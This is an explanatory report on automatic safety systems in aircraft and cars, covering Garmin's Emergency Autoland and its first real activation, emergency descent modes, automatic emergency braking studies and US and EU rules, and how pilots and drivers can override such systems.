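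### Automatic emergency descent

When the SR22 starts descending, it sets a target altitude of 14,000 feet and a speed of 185 knots or Mach 0.42, whichever is lower. In a pressurized aircraft, Garmin's emergency descent mode can respond to cabin altitude instead. After a depressurization, it immediately starts descending to 15,000 feet, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

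A fixed target altitude is simple, but it has to suit the terrain. Colorado's highest peak is about 14,400 feet, so an aircraft at 15,000 feet would clear it by about 600 feet, and one at 14,000 feet would be below the summit.

Honeywell's *Automatic Descent Mode ADM Your Ticket to Operational Safety* describes a system that acts when the autopilot is on, the aircraft is above 30,000 feet and the cabin altitude reaches 9,700 feet. It therefore does not protect a crew flying by hand. The aircraft turns 90 degrees left to move away from others on the same route, and the autothrottle cuts the engines to idle for a fast descent.

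The Airbus A350 also has an automatic emergency descent. *Automatic Emergency Descent System* describes such a system, which shows a warning on the main display and starts a countdown when the cabin altitude passes a preset value. If the pilots neither cancel the warning nor take control, the aircraft moves to one side of its route and the autopilot can take it down to the minimum safe altitude. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. The veto period has to be short because the pilots may have only seconds of useful consciousness.

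A descent can revive a hypoxic crew, but it does little for a pilot who has had a heart attack. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that in 2024 a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A, a small twin turboprop, after its pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. Few passengers could do that, so the next step was a system that also landed the aircraft.

### How Emergency Autoland works

Anyone on board can start Garmin's Emergency Autoland by pressing a guarded button. In a Cirrus, the button is on the ceiling between the front seats, according to EASA's *Emergency Autoland*. The system can also start by itself. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it first stabilizes an aircraft that is flying erratically, or completes an emergency descent, then checks whether the pilot responds and begins the landing sequence if it detects no input.

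The autopilot and autothrottle first hold the wings level and the speed steady, or climb if terrain is nearby, while the computer selects an airport. The airport must have a published satellite-guided approach and be reachable on the remaining fuel. The selection is also based on runway length, wind and weather, with priority given to airports with a control tower. The route avoids known terrain and obstacles, prohibited areas and significant weather.

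Meanwhile, the transponder sends the emergency code 7700, and a synthetic voice broadcasts a Mayday on the pilot's last selected frequency and on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. The system waits 25 seconds so that controllers can start moving other traffic, then announces "pilot incapacitation," the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes until landing. Within 12 miles of the airport, it also broadcasts on the local frequency.

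If the aircraft arrives too high, it descends in a holding pattern before the final approach. The system lowers the flaps and landing gear, flares the aircraft onto the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The aircraft stays on the runway, and the system keeps announcing that a disabled aircraft is there.

Autoland relies heavily on controllers to prevent a collision, because it does not look for other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions or respond to TCAS. It does not check for notices of closed runways and may land against the direction of other traffic. It also cannot perform a go-around, which means abandoning a landing and climbing away. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not attempt to land until the signal returns.

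A pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot key or the disconnect button once. A passenger might do this by accident, so the display then explains how to restart Autoland, according to 50skyshades' *FAA certification for Garmin Autoland on general aviation aircraft achieved*. Straub told The Air Current that Garmin had worried about frantic passengers and designed the touchscreen radio to keep their hands away from the flight controls.

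### A lower standard for emergencies

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but their systems need two or three copies of important equipment and suitable guidance at the airport. Garmin thought these requirements would make Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. It argued that a system for an incapacitated pilot didn't need to meet the airliner target of at most one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. The FAA and EASA generally agreed, although neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed.

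The argument depends on how rarely anyone needs the system:

chance of a fatal failure per hour = chance of incapacitation per hour × chance that Autoland then fails

Suppose, using invented figures, that incapacitation occurs once in a million flight hours and Autoland fails once in a thousand attempts. There would then be one fatal failure per billion flight hours. If pilots used the same equipment for every landing, it would fail once in a thousand flights, and they would have to catch each failure.

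The formula leaves out activations when the pilot is well. An easy override makes such activations less dangerous, but only if the pilot understands what the system is doing.

### From one turboprop to 2,500 aircraft

Garmin began combining its navigation, voice and autopilot technology around 2011. It started flight tests in 2014 and achieved the first fully automatic landing in early 2016. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* and AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) give the main certification steps.

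| Date | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Piper M600/SLS, a single-engine turboprop and the first aircraft with the system |
| Later in 2020 | Daher TBM 940 and Cirrus Vision Jet |
| 2025 | Cirrus SR20 and SR22, the first piston aircraft |
| February 2026 | HondaJet Elite II, the first twin-engine jet |
| Also in 2026 | Embraer Phenom 300EV, Pilatus PC-12 PRO and Epic E1000 AX |

The Epic E1000 AX has several buttons around the cabin that activate Autoland (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Garmin also offers Autoland for existing King Airs in the 200 and 300 series. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit.

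Many of these aircraft fly with one pilot, and if that pilot collapsed, the passengers would have nobody to take over. In March 2026, the company Skyryse announced a competing system that would also land helicopters, but gave no date for it.

### The first emergency landing

On December 20, 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers left Aspen, Colorado. Daleo's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* gives the departure time as about 1:43 p.m. The aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

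AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account of the emergency. The King Air rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

The King Air's Autoland system broadcast a synthetic voice message announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. Another pilot in the area heard this on the guard frequency, then heard a man who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask say that the aircraft had lost pressure. The King Air's pilots wanted to change frequency but couldn't. Someone else on the radio explained that they would first have to cancel Autoland, according to AvBrief's *So Who's Really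 in Charge Here?*.

The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. He cleared it to land on any runway, in case the crew could hear him, and closed the airport to other traffic. The King Air flew a wide circle southeast of the field, lined up with runway 30 right and landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. Firefighters met the aircraft, but nobody on board needed treatment.

The next day, a crew flew the King Air to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without a pressurized cabin. This is consistent with the operator's account, but no official finding has confirmed what failed.

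### Why the pilots let it land

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots had deliberately left Autoland on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not regain control of the radio without taking back control of the aircraft. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

AvBrief found pilots about evenly divided over the decision. Two flight instructors who are married to each other took different sides in *He Says, She Says*, in King Air magazine (Casey and Casey). Joe Casey has trained many pilots for sudden pressure loss, and in his experience those who cope best put on a mask and fly the aircraft by hand. Those who do worst turn to the automation first and often press the wrong buttons. He didn't want the flight to teach pilots that pressing buttons could replace flying skill.

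Deanna Casey defended the crew because they made a safe choice under stress, with information that critics did not have. But she would probably have flown the aircraft herself, and she expected future training to recommend switching the system off in such a case.

His concern about skill is reasonable, but it applies less to this crew, because nobody had pressed the Autoland button. They had to decide whether to interrupt a system that was already working, without knowing what else might fail. Leaving it on was defensible, but it would have been harder to defend if they had known that Autoland could not go around. The King Air's flight manual supplement did not mention that limitation.

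The supplement also limited Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use it, and US rules let a captain break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. The certification had not really covered two healthy pilots watching the system fly.

### Correct action, wrong diagnosis

Joe Casey argued that the landing was not a save, because the pilots would probably have landed safely without Autoland. He is right if a save means preventing a crash. The FAA announced an investigation, and the NTSB began collecting information to decide whether to open one, but neither seems to have published findings. In October 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still described the landing as the only recorded activation of Autoland in a real emergency.

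One success is also weak evidence of reliability, and Garmin's flight tests remain the better evidence.

The system may still be useful despite the lack of a genuine rescue. Casey estimated that aircraft with Autoland had flown about 250,000 hours by December 2025, assuming each flew 150 hours a year. His estimate is probably low, because a fleet that grew steadily from zero in May 2020 to the 1,700 aircraft of December 2025 would have flown about 700,000 hours at that rate. If there were one incapacitation per million hours, the chance of seeing none in 700,000 hours would be about even.

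The mistake about the crew's condition probably came from how the system checks it. According to the FAA's overview, Autoland activates if the pilot gives no input after the emergency descent. This check can't distinguish a pilot who sits back and lets the descent continue from one who has passed out.

Taking over is still the better choice under the expected-loss test described earlier. Let p now be the chance that nobody on board is fit to fly. Suppose that the loss is 1000 in a crash and 10 in an unneeded landing, and that Autoland succeeds 95 percent of the time. If an incapacitated crew would otherwise crash and a fit crew would not have diverted, the system should act whenever p is above about 1 percent. It can therefore be wrong about the crew's condition in most activations and still be worth having, provided that a conscious crew can cancel it.

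Wrongly announcing that the pilots were incapacitated is harder to justify, because it sent rescuers to treat people who weren't ill and misled the controller, who could have used the pilots' help. A better design would let a pilot confirm being awake, which would correct the announcement and free the radios while the autopilot kept flying. A reader of AvBrief suggested a button for this. Garmin said it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it might update training and procedures.

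The Air Current wrote that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system. Blaming them would have been unfair without a manual explaining the system's limits. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, asked what information and control a person needs before being held accountable. A pilot who can't use the normal radio frequencies and doesn't know that the aircraft can't go around has too little of both.

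The decision may seem less unusual in time. Cirrus introduced a whole-aircraft parachute in 1998. Critics have faulted some pilots for using it when they might have landed normally, but its use has become widely accepted, and the company now credits it with saving 270 lives.

### One pilot in an airliner cockpit

On an airliner, the other pilot is the main protection against a pilot's incapacity. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone. A 2025 study for EASA could not adequately show that, in current cockpits, this is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The unsolved problems included fatigue, the loss of a colleague who checks each action, and how to detect that a pilot is incapacitated.

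A Lufthansa flight over Spain in February 2024 had already shown how difficult it could be to detect that a pilot was incapacitated. Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, based on the official Spanish report, describes an Airbus A321 with 205 people on board. The copilot began to have a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left for the toilet.

The copilot moved controls involuntarily for 46 seconds. He switched off one of the flight control computers and pushed a rudder pedal with up to 488 newtons of force, about the weight of 50 kilograms. The aircraft banked five degrees, but the autopilot stayed on and corrected it. In two of three similar cases the investigators examined, unintended inputs disconnected the autopilot, but another pilot was there to take over.

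A monitor that took any control movement as a sign that the pilot was well would have missed the seizure. Prompts like those in the SR22 would have worked better afterward. If they had begun when the movements stopped, the sequence would have ended three minutes later, more than six minutes before the captain returned to his seat.

The captain, who was fit to fly, spent about two and a half minutes trying to get through the locked cockpit door, until the copilot partly recovered and opened it. Because the captain was so close, an automatic diversion would not have been the best response. An earlier alert to the cabin crew could have brought him back sooner without weakening the door's protection against hijackers.

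Airbus has been working on automation for cases in which no pilot can resume control. In 2023, it announced technology trials of a project called DragonFly on an A350-1000, including automatic diversion in cruise and automatic landing. The aircraft would use weather, terrain and airspace information to choose an airport, and would communicate with controllers and the airline. Airlines do not yet have the system in service.

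Landing at more airports will also require better guidance. SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which software used onboard cameras to analyze a runway in real time. Airbus wants the cameras to determine the aircraft's position independently of other sources, including at airports without advanced landing equipment. That would help where satellite signals fail, but the cameras may be least useful in fog because they need to see the runway.

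## Automatic emergency braking and its drivers, 2003 to 2026

Far more people have experienced automatic avoidance in a car than in an aircraft. Carmakers have sold automatic emergency braking (AEB) since 2003, at first mostly as an expensive option, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Fail at Deadliest Crash Speeds* (2022). In 2016, twenty carmakers voluntarily agreed to put AEB on at least 95 percent of their new cars, vans and pickups. They made the agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

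IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that automakers reached the last target of their commitment in 2026. The commitment set a low standard. A car qualified if automatic braking cut its speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do much better.

### From detection to full braking

Most systems use a radar at the front of the car, a camera behind the windshield, or both. The radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, and its closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. The camera detects lane markings and objects such as cars and people. A computer tracks each object and predicts whether it will be in the car's path.

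If it will, the computer divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, much as TCAS does for aircraft.

Suppose a driver looks down at a phone while traveling toward a stopped car at 45 mph (20 meters per second). Manufacturers choose their own thresholds, but a typical sequence might look like this.

| Time to collision | Distance | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 50 m | 45 mph | Warning sounds |
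| 1.7 seconds | 34 m | 45 mph | Partial braking, at 4 m/s² |
| 1.4 seconds | 24.5 m | 40 mph | Full braking, at 8 m/s² |
| – | 4 m | 0 mph | Car stops |

With only the warning, a driver who took a second and a half to brake fully would hit the stopped car at about 20 mph. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, a car with the automatic system would also hit it at about 20 mph. Slowing from 45 mph to 20 would still remove four-fifths of the car's kinetic energy.

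### Braking or steering

A driver can also avoid a stopped car by steering around it, and this limits how early the brakes should act. At full braking of 8 m/s², the last moment to brake comes at

time to collision = closing speed ÷ 16

with the speed in meters per second. The last moment to steer hardly depends on speed. Moving two meters sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
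|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 30 mph | 0.8 s | 0.9 s |
| 50 mph | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 62 mph | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

At city speeds, automatic emergency braking can wait until it is too late for the driver to avoid a crash, as Auto GCAS does in a fighter. On a fast road, it has to act sooner. To avoid a stopped car at 50 mph, it has to brake half a second before an alert driver would need to swerve, so it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to change lanes. A designer can accept these nuisance activations or have the system brake later, which would only reduce the speed of the crash.

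### Bridges, metal plates and turning cars

Many automotive radars measure horizontal direction much better than height. A steel bridge over the road and a metal plate laid over a trench both return strong echoes from straight ahead. The braking system can misclassify either as a stopped car and brake for it, which is a false activation.

A turning car causes a different mistake. When the car ahead slows to turn into a side street, the driver behind can tell that it will soon leave the lane. The computer measures the shrinking gap correctly but may predict that the car will stay in the lane, which leads to a nuisance activation.

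Early systems avoided braking for bridges largely by ignoring radar echoes from anything they had not detected moving, so they could also ignore a broken-down car or a fire engine parked across a lane.

Requiring the camera and radar to agree is a better filter, but it also makes the system miss more stopped cars. As a hypothetical example, suppose the radar detects 98 percent of stopped cars, and the camera detects 98 percent by day and 80 percent at night. If their errors are independent, a system that needs both will detect 96 percent by day and only 78 percent at night.

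The filter may also remove fewer false alarms than its designers expect, because an overpass can both return a radar echo and cast a shadow that the camera misreads. Truck drivers have named overpass shadows and guardrails on curves as triggers of false alarms, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the truckers' magazine Land Line. Two different sensors are still a better check than two of the same kind, as the frozen vanes on the Lufthansa A321 showed.

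### Half as many rear-end crashes

PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, published the largest study of injuries so far, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Nine manufacturers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The nonprofit MITRE, which analyzes the partnership's data, matched these lists to police crash reports from 16 states.

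Nobody knew how far each car had driven. The researchers therefore used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure, on the assumption that a car's own AEB does not affect them. They compared

striking ratio = crashes into the vehicle ahead ÷ crashes in which the car was hit from behind

for cars with and without AEB. If cars without it had a ratio of 0.8 and cars with it had 0.4, AEB would have cut striking crashes by half. The analysis also adjusted for factors such as age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and type of vehicle.

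| Crashes counted | Fewer front-to-rear crashes with AEB | Fewer pedestrian and cyclist crashes with pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. For pedestrians and cyclists, "all" means crashes with at least a possible injury, because other crashes often go unreported to police.

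AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 45.5 percent in 2015 to 2017 models and by 51.6 percent in 2021 to 2023 models. The reduction was smaller for older drivers, in bad weather and in full-size pickups. It was also smaller for the most serious crashes, possibly because of high speeds and drunk drivers, which AEB can't handle. There were too few fatal crashes to analyze separately.

These figures include the effect of collision warnings, because every car with AEB in the study also had one. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2017), IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino had found that the warning alone cut striking crashes by 27 percent, and the warning with AEB cut them by 50 percent. Roughly half of the benefit therefore seems to come from the car braking when the driver brakes too weakly or not at all.

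The researchers also knew only whether a car was built with AEB, not whether it was switched on. People who choose a car with more safety equipment may drive more carefully, and few recent models without AEB remain for comparison. PARTS subtracted an allowance for this from the results for newer cars. The carmakers have an interest in the answer, but results from other countries also show fewer crashes. CarExpert's *Yes this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* cites a finding by the testing body Euro NCAP that AEB cut rear-end crashes by 40 percent.

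### Pedestrians and darkness

The effect on pedestrian and cyclist crashes is much smaller, partly because there is less time. Someone who steps off the curb two meters from a car's path and walks at 1.5 meters per second reaches it in 1.3 seconds. To stop in time from 45 mph, the car has to begin full braking 1.25 seconds before it would hit the person, so the system has almost no time to decide, and it can't brake early for everyone standing on a curb.

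MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* had earlier given the reduction in pedestrian crashes as 9 percent, but it used the same data. A separate IIHS analysis by Cicchino in 2022 found a 27 percent reduction, but none on dark roads without streetlights. PARTS could not detect any difference between light and dark, perhaps because it had too few pedestrian crashes to split by lighting.

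Tests support the finding about darkness. IIHS's president, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that existing systems "weren't performing well in the dark". The motoring organization AAA (2025) lists low light as a remaining problem, along with the high-visibility clothing that road workers and emergency crews wear. That clothing makes people easier for drivers to see, so a worker could reasonably expect it to help automatic braking systems detect them too.

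### Could unneeded braking cancel the benefit?

A car that brakes when there is no hazard may get hit from behind. PARTS treats those crashes as unrelated to AEB, so its method would hide some of this harm. If AEB caused more such crashes, the striking ratio would fall and AEB would look better than it was. PARTS defends its choice by citing comparisons that used vehicles' actual mileage.

The error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If AEB made cars 5 percent more likely to be hit from behind, the true cut in striking crashes would be about 47 percent instead of 49. Suppose a group of cars without AEB hits the vehicle ahead 100 times and is hit from behind 100 times. For the total to stay at 200 with AEB, the cars would have to hit the vehicle ahead about 67 times and be hit from behind about 133 times. Unneeded braking would then have to cause a quarter of the crashes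 in which another driver hit an AEB car from behind.

That is hard to believe of the whole fleet, and insurers would probably have noticed. It could still be true of one badly designed model, which an average over 168 models would not reveal.

### What the complaint files contain

Regulators look for models that brake unexpectedly mainly through complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Owners typically said it happened at highway speed while they were using Tesla's driver assistance, which includes a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, so the fault may lie in the cruise control rather than in emergency braking. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries at that point.

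The same month, NHTSA began investigating 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. It had received 278 complaints, six of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. In April 2024, it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage and widened it to almost 3 million vehicles. Honda had suggested that some owners did not properly understand the system and its limits.

Braking when nothing is in the way is more dangerous in a heavy truck than in a car. NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in their lane. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the case was still open. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck braked for no reason on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median.

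Tesla had about 0.85 complaints per 1,000 cars and Honda 0.16, but these rates don't show how much more often Teslas had phantom braking, because the cars differed in age and mileage and owners who have read about a problem are more likely to report it. Within about three months of the opening of the Tesla investigation, complaints had more than doubled, to 758. Publicity is a more likely explanation for much of the rise than the cars getting worse.

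Underreporting makes any estimate extremely uncertain. Suppose the Teslas had driven 4 billion miles. If owners reported one event in ten, the cars braked needlessly about once in 1.1 million miles, which would hardly matter to most owners. If they reported one in a thousand, the cars did so about once in 11,000 miles, or roughly once a year for an average driver, which might well make most owners turn the system off.

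Complaints help NHTSA decide where to investigate. To measure how often cars brake without a hazard, the agency would need a record of every automatic braking event, the miles driven and enough sensor data to tell whether there was a hazard. Carmakers could collect much of this from connected cars.

### What drivers leave switched on

Checking a car's settings is a more reliable way to learn whether drivers use a system than surveying them. In *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies* (2018), the IIHS researcher Ian Reagan and colleagues checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention, which includes AEB and collision warnings, was on in 93 percent of them, but systems that warn or steer when a car leaves its lane were on in only 51 percent.

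Lane systems react to things that drivers do every day, such as cutting a corner slightly or moving over to pass a cyclist, while AEB may go years without braking. This is a likely reason for the difference. The kind of signal matters too. Owners more often left on lane systems that vibrated than ones that beeped, and passengers who hear a beep know that the driver has made a mistake.

Drivers who switch these systems off also lower the measured crash reductions. If 7 percent of the AEB cars had it off and their drivers were otherwise typical, a 49 percent average reduction would mean a reduction of about 53 percent in the cars that had it on. For lane keeping, PARTS found only a 5 percent reduction in crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. If half the owners had it off, the reduction among the other half would be about 10 percent.

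Experiments suggest that drivers care about why a system was wrong. In a driving simulator, Monica Lees and John Lee (2007) gave some drivers false collision warnings, which seemed random, and others unnecessary ones, which had a visible cause but needed no response. The false warnings reduced the drivers' trust and their willingness to respond. The unnecessary ones increased both, probably because drivers saw the cause and took the warnings as a sign that the system was working.

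If this also holds for braking, a car that slows for a turning vehicle will annoy its driver less than one that slows for a bridge. But the experiment used warnings, which a driver can ignore. Hard braking throws people against their seat belts and may frighten them even when its cause is obvious, so drivers could be less forgiving of braking than of warnings.

### The US rule of 2024

In May 2024, NHTSA replaced the carmakers' modest promise with a demanding standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarizes its main requirements for new cars and light trucks from September 2029:

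- They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.
- They must brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, even where they cannot avoid the crash.
- They must detect pedestrians by day and in the dark.

The 62 mph figure applies only to tests in which the test driver also presses the brake, though too gently to stop in time. If the driver doesn't brake, the car has to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph.

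The rule has two tests for false activations, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. The tests catch gross errors in these two familiar situations, but a car could pass both and still brake needlessly in others, such as when it encounters a shadow.

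NHTSA also prohibited switches whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. A control with another purpose may turn AEB off as a side effect. For example, a towing mode may do so in a car whose AEB can't work safely with a trailer. Drivers of new cars therefore have less choice about AEB than F-16 pilots have about Auto GCAS.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, but its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made only small changes, clarifying the warning signals and correcting an error in one pedestrian test.

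In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration studied it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, the group called the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. Its president had predicted that the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers.

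The carmakers' objection has merit on fast roads, where brakes must act while a driver can still steer away and where unneeded braking does the most harm. In the test described earlier, higher speeds lower p and raise C, but they also raise L because faster crashes are more likely to kill. The objection is much weaker for pedestrians in the dark, where the main problem is that systems fail to detect them.

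On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 for large manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* states that early tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light. The proposal keeps the main performance requirements, allows for small errors in test speeds and adds a check that the car can detect its own AEB faults. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. Despite the headline, the 2029 deadline stays in force unless the agency adopts the change after a 60-day comment period.

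In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the department seeking the delay is also speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too. The comparison is only partly fair, because a driverless car can carry far more expensive sensors. NHTSA is concerned that carmakers could not legally sell models that fail the standard, but it could have addressed this by keeping the 2029 date for the lower-speed tests and delaying only the hardest ones.

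### The European rule

The European Union's requirements took effect earlier and are less demanding. All new cars have needed AEB that responds to other vehicles since July 2024, and AEB that responds to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The technical regulation behind these rules requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds up to about 25 mph. At that speed, braking can still prevent a crash after it is too late to steer around the stopped car, so the system can wait until the driver can no longer avoid the crash.

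European drivers may switch AEB off, but doing so takes at least two deliberate steps, and the system turns back on the next time they start the car. This lets a driver disable a faulty system for one trip without the risk of leaving it off for years. While phantom braking remains unmeasured, this is better than forbidding drivers to switch AEB off, although those who distrust the system can repeat the steps every time they drive.

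### How drivers differ from pilots

Airline pilots practice responding to RAs in a simulator, and the F-16 test pilots flew hundreds of recoveries before squadrons received Auto GCAS. Most drivers get no training in AEB. It may first activate on a busy road, and they may not know whether it prevented a crash or malfunctioned. A car sold to the general public has to work for people who have never read the manual, even though Honda may be partly right that owners misunderstood the system.

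Drivers learn less from each event than fighter pilots do. A pilot can watch a recording of the recovery after the flight, but a driver whose car brakes by itself usually gets only a message on the dashboard. If there was a real hazard, the driver may believe that they were about to brake anyway. If there was none, nobody explains what the sensors detected. A short clip from the car's camera, marking the object that triggered the braking, would address both problems.

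## Override switches and the power to turn a system off

US and European regulators disagree about whether drivers should be able to switch off automatic braking. Aircraft designers have argued over the same question for pilots since the 1980s, and they have given pilots five main ways to stop an automatic system. The pilot can hold down a switch, overpower the system, disconnect it, select a mode that does less, or cut off its power or data.

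| Override | Example | Speed | Easy to do by accident? | Likely to stay off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a switch | Garmin's ESP | Under a second | Yes, with a tight grip | No, protection returns on release |
| Overpower it | Boeing 777 limits | Under a second | Only with a hard pull | No |
| Disconnect it | Autopilot flying an RA | Under a second | Yes | Until someone re-engages it |
| Select a lesser mode | TCAS set to TAs only | Seconds | Less so if the switch has a guard | Yes |
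| Cut power or data | Airbus air data units | Seconds to minutes | Rarely | Yes, often for the whole flight |

Cutting off data takes longest because the crew first has to work out what is wrong, which took the Lufthansa 1829 crew most of an hour.

The position of a switch matters too. Some aircraft have a stick pusher, which moves the control column forward to prevent a stall. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, compares ways to stop a faulty pusher. The Embraer EMB-145 has a button on the control yoke, while the Canadair CRJ has a toggle switch next to the captain's knee. Some earlier aircraft had no switch, so the crew had to keep pulling against the pusher.

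Accidentally switching to a reduced mode can be as dangerous as failing to find the switch. In March 2022, an F-16 pilot over Louisiana unintentionally moved a switch that puts the flight controls on backup software. According to the U.S. Air Force, the pilot ejected after wrongly concluding that the jet was out of control.

### Hard limits on the A320, soft limits on the 777

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with full envelope protection. Its limits are hard, meaning that the computers normally keep the aircraft from stalling, banking too steeply, flying too fast or exceeding 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick.

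Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. Near a limit, the controls get heavier and the pilot gets warnings, but a pilot who keeps pulling can exceed it. A guarded overhead switch shuts off the main flight computers and connects the pilot's controls directly to the control surfaces. Airbus crews cannot select the equivalent mode by hand, according to Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*.

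Hard limits let a frightened pilot use all the performance the system allows. In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, as its crew tried to climb away. Investigators concluded that if the pilots had held the wing exactly at the angle that sets off the stall warning, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact. Holding that angle by hand is hard, but an A320 pilot only has to pull the stick fully back, and the computers control the angle.

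Rogers, an A320 captain, accepted that fly-by-wire might have made a difference at Cali, but doubted that designers could foresee every emergency. In 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and skimmed over the water. There was too little weight on the wheels, so the computers treated the aircraft as still flying and locked out reverse thrust. By the time the brakes and other systems became available, the aircraft could not stop before the end of the runway.

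He also wanted pilots to be able to pull more than 2.5 g, since regulations require an airliner's structure to withstand 50 percent more than that without failing. By the formula for height lost in a pull-up, an airliner in a 30-degree dive at 200 meters per second loses about 350 meters at 2.5 g and 190 meters at 3.75 g. If the airliner is only 250 meters above the ground, the pilot has to exceed the 2.5 g limit to survive. Aviation Today (1999) describes a China Airlines 747SP whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover from a high-speed upset over the Pacific in 1985. But an A320's bank and speed protections would probably have resisted such an upset long before anyone needed to pull that hard.

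In flight tests, pilots from Rogers's association flew terrain escapes in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 and found no distinct advantage for the 777's soft limits. They reached a target pull-up faster and more consistently in the A330, which has hard limits. They still preferred the 777's limits, which Rogers acknowledged was a subjective judgment about emergencies that designers might not have foreseen. He recommended combining hard limits with a button that removes them.

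The F-16's original flight-control limits prevented pilots from recovering from a deep stall, in which the aircraft stays at a very high angle of attack, so they had to eject. Engineers later added a manual override.

Airbus has kept its hard limits and, since 2020, has made more protections available after faults that put the aircraft in a degraded mode, according to Airbus (2023). This helps as long as those protections don't rely on the faulty data.

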